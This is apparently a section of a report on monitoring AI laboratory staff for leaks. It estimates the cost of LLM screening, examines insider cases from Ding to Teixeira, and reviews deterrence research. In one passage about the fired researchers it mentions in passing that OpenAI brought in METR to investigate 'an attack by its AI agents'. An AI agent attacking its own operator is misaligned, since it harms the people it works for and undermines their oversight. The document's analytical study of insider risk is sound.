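The table assumes 3,000 employees who each write 100 short emails and chat messages a day, over 250 working days. Prices differ widely between models and change often, so the table uses round figures of $1 per million tokens for a small model and $10 for a strong one.

| What the model reads | Tokens per day | Yearly cost, small model | Yearly cost, strong model |
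|---|---|---|---|
| Every message once, in bulk (50 tokens each) | 15 million | $3,750 | $37,500 |
| Every message separately, with context and instructions (2,000 tokens each) | 600 million | $150,000 | $1.5 million |
| Transcripts of 1,500 hours of meetings a day (12,000 tokens an hour) | 18 million | $4,500 | $45,000 |

The thorough version in the second row costs between $50 and $500 per employee per year. The model's short verdicts would add a few percent, because companies usually charge more for text that a model writes than for text it reads. A laboratory that runs its own models would pay only for the computing, and it could reduce the cost further by screening messages with a small model and sending only the doubtful ones to a strong model. These estimates are rough, but even a cost several times higher would not stop a company that pays its researchers very large salaries.

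Human readers would cost much more. Reading 300,000 messages a day at ten seconds each would take 833 hours, the full-time work of about 104 people. If each cost the laboratory $100,000 a year, the total would exceed $10 million a year. Each reader would also be a new insider with access to everyone's secrets.

Someone still has to check the messages a model flags. If the model wrongly flagged one innocent message in 1,000, it would raise 300 false alarms a day. Checking them at 15 minutes each would occupy nine or ten analysts and cost nearly $1 million a year, several times as much as the small model. An innocent employee who writes 25,000 messages a year would trigger about 25 of these alarms.

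### Jokes, dissent and second languages

A laboratory might ask a language model to detect sensitive disclosures or to judge employees' intent. To detect a disclosure, the model could, for example, compare messages with a list of secret facts and check whether the recipient is allowed to know them. This task has a fairly definite answer, and the laboratory can test the model by planting sample messages. Judging intent, such as whether an angry employee is planning to leak, is much harder to test, because there are few known leakers to learn from and nobody can check what an innocent person was thinking.

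There is little published evidence on how well language models do either job with real workplace messages, since the tests described earlier used simulated records. Current models are stronger than those tested and would probably make fewer mistakes, but several kinds of message would remain difficult because the text lacks the necessary information.

Jokes complicate the monitoring of staff messages. An engineer who writes "time to sell the weights and buy a boat" after a bad meeting is almost certainly joking, and a model will usually recognize this, particularly if it can see the laughing replies. But if the model ignores every such message, a real leaker can disguise an offer or a hint as a joke.

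Misreading dissent is a more serious problem, because a worried employee and a potential whistleblower may write the same things. Someone who writes "The board has to hear about this" could be about to leak information or could be proposing a topic for the next meeting. An employee who argues that outside experts should see the test results may be doing their job. If the model treats criticism as a warning sign, it will direct the security team's attention to the people who raise safety problems, even if nobody intended this.

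A model can misinterpret **second-language English**. A French speaker might write "I will expose the method to the Paris team tomorrow", meaning "present", because the French verb *exposer* can mean that. A strong model would probably interpret this correctly, but a cheap one processing messages in bulk might not. Such errors would fall mainly on foreign staff, who are already more likely to be flagged for their travel and contacts abroad. An analyst who sees one alert about a person's wording and another about their travel could treat them as independent evidence, even though both result from the person's nationality.

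Even people who know all the facts disagree about what counts as a leak. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what information. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #8* gives Aschenbrenner's side. Six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming memo with outside researchers after removing what he considered confidential. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) in 2027 or 2028. By this account, that timetable was already part of his team's public mission.

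A model given the memo could quickly identify that line. To decide whether sharing it was a leak, the model would also need information about what the company had already published, what the researcher's managers allowed, and how the company applied its rules to other people. OpenAI faulted Aschenbrenner for not remembering who had received the memo, but it was a Google Doc, so the company could still have looked up the recipients itself.

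### The search for the source of the Astra article

OpenAI's attempt to trace a leak in September 2026 shows how an investigation can reach the limits of a company's own systems. On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a method that improved a forthcoming model but made less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak of design details and looked for the source.

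Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the security team then called in three members of the safety staff, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. It then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The company reportedly suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, partly in disappearing messages.

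News of the dismissals broke on 1 October. OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers handled sensitive information outside its procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They deny breaking the rules or telling The Information about the concerns over Astra. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an attack by its AI agents. He said that communicating with METR was his job and that the company had objected to how he did it. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three had written in a letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

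Free Press Journal's account does not mention the leak-tracing ChatGPT, so the case is not evidence that the tool works. Such a tool might have found who knew about Astra's design by searching Slack and documents, but it could not have read Signal messages, so the investigators needed the phones. If the senders had set their messages to disappear, even an unlocked phone might have shown only that a conversation had taken place.

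The search started with an article in the press, but OpenAI's public statements accuse the three of mishandling information, not of being the article's source. Any broad search through people's communications is likely to have this result, because most employees have probably broken some rule on handling information. A laboratory that reads everything will find many such violations and may still not learn who the leaker was.

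## How insiders have been caught or missed

OpenAI's search for the source of the Astra article ended in three dismissals, with no public finding about who spoke to the press. Court papers and official reviews give clearer answers in other cases, including three at AI companies and three in the US government. An employer may learn that a secret has leaked long before it knows who was responsible, and the two discoveries often rest on different evidence, so they need to be examined separately in each case.

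### The recorder behind the television

Abdulrahman Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had no authority to enter the executive conference room where staff found a hidden recorder on about 30 September 2026. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it on about 28 September. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations and is presumed innocent. Constantin (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that the judge has set the trial for 20 January 2027.

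The Justice Department credits OpenAI staff, not an automated alert, with finding the recorder. Software that scores computer activity would have had little chance of finding it, because the device sat behind a television and recorded speech. Two days is very fast to discover a leak, but luck may have helped, since few companies routinely check behind televisions.

OpenAI said it traced the device to a specific employee by using its AI models to work out what it was and where it had come from, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). The company has not explained what the models did. They may have made a connection that investigators would have missed, or only sped up a search of camera footage and computer logs that would have identified the same person a few days later.

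The complaint relies on more conventional evidence. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, according to Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*. The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, but one had been installed by 5 October, when it allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. Security staff also reported finding a second circuit board of the same make in a bag he had left in a printer room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, nine days after the discovery.

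About six weeks before the recorder incident, Alfozan had allegedly asked an internal AI tool which meeting rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met. OpenAI did not immediately answer *Fortune*'s question about whether anyone had noticed these requests at the time. People who organize meetings ask such questions every day, so an alert on them would mostly have flagged innocent staff. The logs were much more useful once investigators were trying to explain the recorder.

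It is still unclear whether the device exposed any secrets. Investigators could not recover or decrypt the files on its memory card, and the affidavit does not establish that it captured a conversation. Prosecutors also allege that someone asked a chatbot about adding live listening to such a recorder, so the card alone may not show whether anyone heard the executives. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

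The motive is equally uncertain. Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) quotes a court filing in which they left open whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They also wrote in the filing that more charges might follow. Prosecutors told the court he had been days away from fleeing to Saudi Arabia. His lawyers replied that he had bought the one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for a stay during his paternity leave, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). They also said he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview the following month.

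### Copied files at Google and xAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had legitimate access to much of what he took. He worked on software for the data centers where Google trains AI models. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to trial evidence summarized in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese startup, and then founded another.

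Google monitored its network throughout, logging certain data transfers, and was already using Facade. It is not publicly known whether Facade ever ranked Ding highly, and Google does not rely on it to catch people who misuse files relevant to their own work.

The 2024 indictment describes how Google discovered Ding's copying. In early December 2023 the company detected a smaller, later upload, and an investigator questioned Ding about it. Ding replied that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then cut off his access and searched his past network activity, which revealed the earlier copying. The first upload had taken place about 19 months before.

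Ding's explanation probably sounded reasonable, because engineers like to keep evidence of what they have built. But the trial evidence shows that he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer after the interview, less than two weeks before he resigned. Google had an alert about the right person and still lost control of the files. If it had searched his full history when the alert came, it might have found the main theft about three weeks sooner, though the files would already have been in his personal account for months.

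According to the indictment, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while he was in China, making it appear that he was at work. An automated system that compared his badge records with his computer activity would have had the wrong location for him.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, the Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had meant to work with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

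On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing. The judge's description of the theft should worry a laboratory more than reassure it, because a disorganized amateur went unnoticed for a year and a half at a company with some of the best monitoring in the industry, and a trained spy would presumably have been more careful.

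Monitoring seems to have worked faster at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had left for a job at OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop on 25 July and resigned a few days later, and that staff discovered the copying on 11 August when they reviewed logs from software meant to detect it. If these allegations are accurate, xAI discovered the copying in about two and a half weeks, compared with 19 months at Google.

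The software recorded the transfer, but nobody acted on the record until the engineer had gone, which was too late to keep the files inside the company. xAI then had to rely on the courts to limit the damage, with mixed results. It also sued OpenAI, but a judge permanently dismissed that suit in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI staff, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The ruling did not decide what any individual employee had taken.

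### Secrets that surfaced in public

Edward Snowden worked on the computer systems of the National Security Agency (NSA) as a contractor, first for Dell and then for Booz Allen Hamilton. He held a Top Secret clearance, and his administrator privileges let him reach far more documents than an ordinary analyst could. A 2016 House Intelligence Committee review dates the start of his mass downloading to July 2012. The public learned of it about eleven months later, from *The Guardian*'s first article on 5 June 2013. Snowden was already in Hong Kong and identified himself four days later.

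The NSA had monitoring software that might have caught Edward Snowden. In October 2013 Reuters reported that the agency had not installed the latest version at the Hawaii site where he worked, because the site lacked the network capacity to run it. The software might have failed anyway, since administrators like him routinely move large numbers of files.

How much Snowden took is disputed. The committee put the figure at about 1.5 million documents, far more than journalists have published. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received documents from him, has called the committee's review dishonest. Neither side disputes that Snowden took documents out of the building and the country without his employer stopping him.

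Jack Teixeira's colleagues noticed him much earlier. He maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard and had held a Top Secret clearance since 2021. In early 2022 he began sharing classified information with an online group on Discord, a chat platform popular with video-game players. At first he typed it out, and later he posted photographs of documents. Other users spread the images, and *The New York Times* reported on them on 6 April 2023. The FBI arrested him a week later, after he had been leaking for about 14 months.

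The Air Force Inspector General's report, released in December 2023, is the best official account of colleagues failing to report an insider. Members of Teixeira's unit knew of as many as four incidents. In September 2022 someone saw him taking notes on classified intelligence and apparently putting them in his pocket. The next month supervisors told him to stop looking into intelligence unrelated to his job. In January 2023 a colleague saw him reading such material again, but he kept his access throughout.

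Some members of the unit knew more but deliberately kept the details from security officials because they feared the officials would overreact. The Inspector General judged that a proper report from any of them would probably have stopped the leaks several months sooner. Also, nobody monitored what staff printed or closely supervised the small night crews.

Discord's account records helped the FBI identify Teixeira, and government records showed that he had opened one of the leaked documents about a day before its contents appeared online. He had also searched a classified system for the word "leak" on the day the newspaper story came out. These records helped to prove who was responsible, but none had led anyone to stop him during the previous year, even though user-behavior analytics should be good at detecting searches for intelligence unrelated to an employee's work.

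Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November. The case of Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, was similar but moved much faster. Top Secret information he had passed on appeared on social media in October 2024, according to *Former CIA Analyst Pleads Guilty to Transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information*, a notice carried by MCAC, a Maryland intelligence-sharing center. The FBI arrested him in mid-November. As with Teixeira, investigators learned from the published material which documents to look for in the access records.

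### A volunteer in the insider-threat office

Nathan Laatsch knew a great deal about how the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) looked for leakers. He was an information technology specialist in its Insider Threat Division, had worked at the agency since 2019, and held a Top Secret clearance. An FBI affidavit describes his knowledge of how the agency monitored its computer users, according to Law&Crime. ClearanceJobs reported that he also believed he would notice if the agency opened a case on him.

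A U.S. government employee was caught because he emailed a friendly foreign government early in 2025, objecting to the Trump administration and offering classified information. The FBI received a tip about the offer and began an operation in March, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information*. The administration had taken office on 20 January, so the operation began no more than about ten weeks after the email.

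Laatsch had attached photographs of his government identity cards with his name and face blacked out. The FBI identified him from other details on one of the cards, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. An undercover agent then posed as a representative of the foreign government. Laatsch left a storage device with nine classified documents for the agent in a park on 1 May, and the FBI arrested him on 29 May when he tried to deliver more. He pleaded guilty in August 2026, and his sentencing is scheduled for 27 January 2027.

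Between mid-April and mid-May, cameras at the Defense Intelligence Agency recorded an employee writing notes at his desk and hiding them in his clothing. The FBI was already investigating him, and the footage confirmed its suspicions. It isn't public whether the agency's ordinary monitoring would have flagged him. Copying by hand leaves no record of a transfer, and an employee who reads documents he is cleared to read may not look unusual.

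Checks on Laatsch's life outside work would probably not have helped either. His motive was political, and he told the undercover agent that he did not need money and would rather have citizenship of the other country. Continuous vetting might have picked up a public post or a colleague's concern, but the prosecution's account begins with the tip.

This is the only one of the six cases in which the authorities clearly stopped an insider before the intended recipient obtained the documents, and the outcome depended heavily on whom he contacted. A hostile state would have had good reason to keep his email secret and perhaps teach him better security. Most known American spies volunteered, which is risky because the first message may reach the wrong reader, whereas someone recruited in private by a foreign service doesn't have to send one.

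### What first revealed each person

The table sorts the cases by the event that first brought the person or the leak to the attention of someone who acted on it. Times are measured from the first known act, so they may be too short.

| Person | What came first | Kind of discovery | Time taken | Had secrets already left? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulrahman Alfozan (alleged) | Staff found a recorder | Physical search or chance find | About 2 days | Unknown |
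| Linwei Ding | Google detected a later upload; news of his company then exposed the main theft | Network monitoring, then outside information | About 19 months | Yes |
| Xuechen Li (alleged) | xAI reviewed its security logs | Network monitoring | About 2.5 weeks | Yes, according to xAI |
| Edward Snowden | Newspaper articles | Publication | About 11 months | Yes |
| Jack Teixeira | Leaked images spread online | Publication, after colleagues had failed to report him fully | About 14 months | Yes |
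| Nathan Laatsch | The FBI heard about his offer | Outside tip | At most about 10 weeks | Apparently only to the FBI |

Network monitoring helped catch two people, Ding and Li, both at AI companies, but only after the files had left. Both worked with code and documents on company computers, where a laboratory can see copying, so a stricter system could have blocked the transfers instead of recording them. Such a system would not have found a recorder in a conference room or notes in someone's clothing.

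No row lists colleagues as the decisive source, but Teixeira's case suggests that they could have been. His colleagues saw the behavior months before the press did. The unit lacked people willing to pass on everything they knew, and software that reads more logs would not directly have fixed that.

Surveillance records were valuable in nearly every case once someone was under suspicion, but they mostly helped establish who was responsible rather than prevent the act. Camera footage supports the charge against Alfozan, network history showed how much Ding had copied, and document logs tied Teixeira to the leaked files. AI can make such investigations much faster, as OpenAI says it did with the recorder.

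Six cases are too few to estimate how often each method succeeds. They are also prominent cases, so they overrepresent people who published what they took or whose trials attracted attention. An employer that quietly blocks a transfer and dismisses the employee may never tell anyone, so successful prevention is probably more common than the table suggests.

### Spies nobody has found

The table leaves out undetected leakers. This distorts the mix of cases as well as the total, because some kinds of leak are much easier to discover than others. In a hypothetical group of 100 leakers, 30 publish what they take and 70 pass it quietly to a rival or a foreign state. If investigators identify 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, the known cases will consist of 27 publishers and 14 quiet leakers. Publishers would then make up about 66% of known cases but only 30% of all leakers. A laboratory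 that designed its defenses around the known cases would prepare mainly for leaks to the press.

A table of known spies also makes detection look faster than it is, because it leaves out spies who have not yet been caught. A table compiled in 2000 would have omitted both Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes. Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. The FBI identified him only after it paid a Russian source for material from his handlers' file. Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 16 years. A colleague reported suspicions about her in 1996, but the security official who interviewed her found too little to pursue, and the FBI did not arrest her until September 2001.

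Larger studies of espionage are of limited help in showing how insiders are caught. The fullest public collection is Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, which the Defense Department's personnel security research center published in 2017. It covers 209 people and is most useful on their backgrounds, motives and methods. Like any collection of known cases, it leaves out spies who were never identified. Reliable counts of how spies were first detected are scarce, partly because governments often conceal the role of a defector, an intercepted message or a source inside a foreign service.

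Better counts exist for other kinds of insider crime. A 2004 study by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon's CERT program examined 23 incidents in banking and finance. People with no responsibility for security, many of them customers, detected the insider in 61% of the incidents. Computer monitoring has improved a lot since then, so that figure is a poor guide to what current software could do.

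*Occupational Fraud 2024*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers a more recent and much larger sample of 1,921 cases of fraud by employees and managers around the world. Tips exposed 43% of them, more than three times as many as any other method, and over half of the tips came from employees. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

These proportions may not carry over to an AI laboratory. Fraud usually causes a loss that someone may eventually notice, such as missing money or an invoice for goods that never arrived, but a person who copies a training method leaves the original in place. Customers and suppliers, who provide many of the tips about fraud, would also have no way of knowing about the copying. Theft of secrets is therefore probably harder to discover than fraud.

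A laboratory can measure how many leakers it misses only when it already knows who they are, as Google did with the volunteers in its Facade trial. Such a test is artificial and can't reproduce a spy who waits for years, but it includes the misses that a list of arrests leaves out. A laboratory could run similar tests by placing a recorder behind a television or having a false recruiter make an offer.

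## Whether being watched deters leaking

Most of the insiders in these cases had passed on secrets before anyone stopped them. Monitoring would have done more good if it had deterred them from leaking at all. Deterrence is attractive to a monopolist because it could prevent even leaks that no software can detect. How well it works depends on who the would-be leakers are and what they want.

### The deterrence condition

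The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in 1968. It treats a crime as a gamble, in which an employee leaks if the gain is worth more to them than the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it:

$$G > qF.$$

Here $G$ is the value of the gain to the employee, $F$ is the harm the punishment would do them, and $q$ is the employee's own estimate of the chance of punishment.

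Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival offers an engineer $2 million for a training method, and the engineer counts a ruined career and a few years in prison as a $10 million loss. If the engineer thinks the chance of punishment is 5%, the expected penalty is only $500,000 and the sale looks worthwhile. At 30%, the expected penalty is $3 million and the engineer refuses. The break-even point is 20%. Harsher punishment could in theory also deter the sale, but at a 5% chance the penalty would have to exceed $40 million, which is more than most people have to lose.

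The buyer can also offer more. At $4 million, the break-even chance of punishment rises to 40%, and above $10 million the engineer would sell even if punishment were certain. Many companies would be unwilling to pay that much, but a state that wanted to end an AI monopoly probably would pay it.

The chance of punishment, $q$, is the product of the chances of detection, identification and punishment after identification. If the laboratory notices half of all leaks, identifies the culprit in 60% of those cases and can always have the culprit punished, $q$ is 30%. An engineer who plans to be living abroad before being identified might put the last chance at 10%, which reduces $q$ to 3%. Even perfect detection and identification would then raise $q$ only to 10%, for an expected penalty of $1 million, so no improvement in monitoring would stop the $2 million sale. The prospect of exile would deter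 some people, though.

The formula is a poor fit for people who leak out of conscience. An engineer who believes that a leak would prevent a disaster may consider it worth any personal penalty. A very large $G$ can represent this, but then the formula predicts only that the person will leak, whatever the laboratory does. Some of these people also expect investigators to identify them. Edward Snowden, who soon named himself, was evidently not relying on staying hidden. If someone already puts $q$ near 100%, more monitoring can barely raise it.

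Monitoring might still deter such a person if it could stop the secret from getting out, because they may be willing to go to prison only if their warning reaches the public. If $s$ is the chance that the leak succeeds, the condition becomes $sG > qF$. Blocking a transfer lowers $s$, whereas tracing a leak afterwards affects only $q$. A laboratory worried about leaks motivated by conscience therefore gains more from blocking than from tracing, although it can't block leaks made in conversation.

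### Certainty against severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity, but evidence from ordinary crime suggests that offenders respond more to the chance. In *Deterrence*, a review of this research, Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension, not the severity of the punishment, deters crime. In Florida, for example, penalties rise sharply when a young offender turns 18, but researchers found almost no drop in offending at that age. By contrast, when police doubled their patrols in high-crime spots in one randomized experiment, calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

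One explanation is that an arrest does harm of its own, such as disgrace among friends and family and the loss of a job, whatever sentence a court later imposes. This probably applies strongly to AI researchers, because one known to have sold secrets would struggle to find work at any leading laboratory, even without a conviction.

In laboratory experiments reported in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2012) found that a harsher penalty deterred people more than an equivalent rise in the chance of punishment, contrary to Nagin's conclusion. The results may be compatible, because many of the studies Nagin reviewed concern additions to already long sentences, and a few more years may make little difference to someone already facing ten.

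Even the perceived risk of getting caught has only modest effects on behavior. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review for a US defense research program, cites a study in which differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. He also cites an estimate that a risk has little or no influence on behavior until people think it is around 30%. In Google's trial, Facade would have caught only 20% to 27% of the volunteer insiders. If the 30% threshold applied to leaking, employees who knew Facade's detection rate might ignore the risk. But Tyler points out that people generally overestimate their risk of getting caught, and that deterrence relies heavily on this mistake.

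How far this applies to leaking secrets is uncertain. Someone who plans a sale for months has time to weigh the risks, so a paid thief may fit the formula better than a drunken brawler does. Tyler's review supports this, reporting that deterrence works for crimes with an economic motive, such as burglary, but not for crimes committed in the heat of the moment. It also reports that weighing risks against benefits is not usually central to terrorism. Leaking is a very different act, but someone who leaks out of political conviction may be similarly hard to deter.

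Nagin thinks that police, too, deter crime mainly by visibly standing guard rather than by investigating afterwards. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Leaking resembles fraud more than robbery, because it happens out of sight and the offender has legitimate access. A laboratory could imitate a guard by displaying a warning when someone opens an unusual file, or by requiring a second person's approval. Tracing tools such as OpenAI's leak-hunting ChatGPT are closer to detective work, which Nagin thinks probably adds little to the risk that offenders face. That judgment predates current AI, which may have made tracing much more effective.

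### Experiments with monitored workers

Restaurants provide the best field evidence that monitoring can reduce dishonesty at work. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants in five American chains that installed software to detect theft by waiters. In one common scam, a waiter moves a drink from a paid bill to a new customer's bill and keeps one of the two payments. The software sent managers a weekly report naming the waiters responsible for the most blatant cases. The installation team's schedule, not the amount of theft, determined when each restaurant got the software, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those still waiting. The vendor also ran the software on older sales records and found earlier thefts that managers had not known about.

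Detectable theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. The reduction grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, although the researchers could not follow every restaurant for that long. Most of the improvement came from the same waiters changing their behavior, as we would expect if monitoring deterred theft. A few managers fired thieves, but most were reluctant to and instead announced the software or let word of it spread. The waiters might have switched to scams that the software could not detect, but revenue also rose by about 7%, which suggests that the restaurants did benefit.

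Nagin and others had earlier run an experiment at a telemarketing company that paid bonuses for pledges. The company deducted pledges it could not confirm. For the experiment, it told staff about fewer of these than it had found, to make its checks seem weaker. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, cheating increased, but a substantial number of employees did not cheat more, so their honesty evidently did not depend on the checks.

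Other studies suggest that monitoring can damage that kind of honesty. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, first surveyed more than 100 US employees. Those whose employers monitored them were more likely to steal office equipment, ignore instructions and work slowly on purpose. That could mean that employers monitor workplaces where people misbehave, so the researchers ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half of them they would work under electronic surveillance and gave everyone a chance to cheat. The monitored group cheated more, and its members were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behavior. The article doesn't state how large these differences were.

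For another experiment, *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (2013), Belot and Schröder hired students to identify euro coins and monitored the quality of some students' work. Monitoring improved the work only when mistakes carried a large penalty, and it made students considerably less punctual whatever the penalty. About 10% of the students stole, and monitoring had no effect on theft. According to a seminar summary from the Tinbergen Institute, the researchers' explanation is that workers retaliate against an employer who distrusts them.

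These results are easier to reconcile if monitoring mainly reduces the misconduct it can detect and can encourage misconduct elsewhere. Laird and Bailey, in *Does Monitoring Reduce the Agent's Preference for Honesty?*, tested this idea on people who had just taken part in another experiment, with or without monitoring. They then paid everyone for performance on a simple task. Half the participants reported their own scores and could safely cheat, while the researchers verified the rest. People who had been monitored tended to cheat when they could, while those who had not been monitored tended to be honest.

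Thiel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the restaurant results. Targeted monitoring can work when it leads to a prompt response to one kind of misconduct, but many employers also depend on their staff's own sense of right and wrong. The waiters also had more at stake than participants in an experiment, because they could lose their jobs.

At an AI laboratory, monitoring could deter the copying of model weights, as it deterred theft by waiters, but resentment of the monitoring could lead to more leaks in private conversation. Suppose that half the expected leaks come from people who weigh the risks and half from people with a grievance. If monitoring reduces the first group's leaks by 60% and doesn't affect the second group's, the total falls by 30%. But if it also angers enough people to increase the second group's leaks by 60%, the total stays the same.

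None of these studies measured leaks of valuable secrets, and a waiter's theft of a few dollars is a poor model for espionage. Even if the best result carried over and cut each employee's yearly risk by 22%, the chance of a serious leak over five years at the imagined laboratory with 1,000 staff would fall only from 39% to about 32%, still far above the 5% target.

### Reducing the wish to leak

A laboratory can also try to give its staff less reason to leak. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, whose CERT division created the standard test data for detecting insider threats, has studied this approach for a decade. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) examined three cases in which disgruntled insiders deliberately did harm. All three felt unsupported by their employer. Only one was on bad terms with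 colleagues, and one was still fairly engaged in the job.

The researchers then surveyed insider-threat specialists at 23 organizations. Theft and sabotage involving computers were less common where employees felt that their employer valued them, cared about their well-being and treated them fairly. On five-point scales, each extra point of perceived support was associated with about one point less misbehavior (a slope of −1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.71 to −0.41). The slope for fairness alone was smaller, at −0.35.

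This evidence is suggestive but weak. One person answered for each organization and had to guess how colleagues felt, and only 22% of the 23 respondents answered every question. A specialist who disliked their employer might also have rated it poorly on everything. Moore and colleagues warn that the results don't generalize to other organizations or establish cause and effect.

They also simulated an organization of about 1,000 people, in which disgruntled insiders caused about six incidents in 20 years. When dissatisfied employees became satisfied 50% faster and satisfied ones became dissatisfied 50% more slowly, the number of incidents halved to about three. The model assumes that every incident starts with dissatisfaction, so reducing dissatisfaction was bound to prevent some of them. Three incidents in 20 years would still be too many for a monopolist. If they occurred at random, the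 chance of at least one in any five-year period would be about 53%, though not every incident would be a serious leak.

Employers can combine better treatment with monitoring. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, a later article on the Carnegie Mellon work, treats monitoring and sanctions as essential but recommends pairing them with measures that make them fairer. For example, an employer that punishes rule violations should also have a confidential grievance procedure, and its investigators should look for evidence of a suspect's innocence as well as guilt. The experiment by Thiel and colleagues supports this approach, since monitored participants cheated less if the administrator treated them respectfully and paid the promised reward.

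People who might leak from conscience may care more about having a credible way to raise concerns inside the company than about pay or praise. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous has less reason to call a reporter if someone with the power to delay its release will listen and explain the decision. The channel has to change some decisions, and people who use it must not suffer for it. Otherwise, it only helps the laboratory identify its critics. Some people will still leak after losing the argument. The law also gives employees ways to report concerns outside the company that the company cannot block.

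Fair treatment also affects whether colleagues report what they see. Tyler finds that people are more willing to help an authority they regard as legitimate, and that its legitimacy in their eyes depends largely on whether its procedures seem fair. Jack Teixeira's colleagues, who feared an overreaction, might have reported everything they knew if they had trusted security officials to respond fairly.

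Considerate management will not win over someone who joined the laboratory on behalf of a foreign service, or an engineer whose relatives that service is threatening. Moore and colleagues studied only disgruntled insiders, so their findings don't cover these cases. Good treatment may still help indirectly, because recruiters look for resentment and a contented employee is more likely to report being approached. A threatened engineer might also ask the laboratory for help if it had a record of protecting people instead of dismissing them. But a laboratory has to rely on vetting, access limits and detection against agents who were already working for a state when hired.

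### Open and covert monitoring

Monitoring deters people only if they know about it or suspect it, though secret monitoring can still catch them. Suppose ten engineers each receive the $2 million offer from the earlier example, and the laboratory's monitoring would lead to punishment in 30% of cases. If the monitoring is secret and the engineers think the risk is 5%, all ten sell, and the laboratory catches three on average, after they have already sold the secret. If all ten know the true figure, none sells. Real engineers would differ in how much they had to lose and how far they believed the laboratory, so the contrast would be weaker.

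The field studies fit this account. The telemarketing company changed only how closely its staff thought it was checking, which changed how much they cheated. Restaurant managers fired few people, but the restaurants still benefited, probably because waiters had heard about the software.

Employees who know exactly how a monitoring system works can avoid it. Nathan Laatsch knew how his agency monitored its computers, and he copied documents by hand. A laboratory can make this harder by telling employees that it logs access to files, reads work messages and investigates leaks, while keeping the alert thresholds and the location of any decoy files secret. It would also have to publicize some of the cases it solves, because dismissing leakers quietly avoids embarrassment but teaches the rest of the staff nothing about the risk of being caught.

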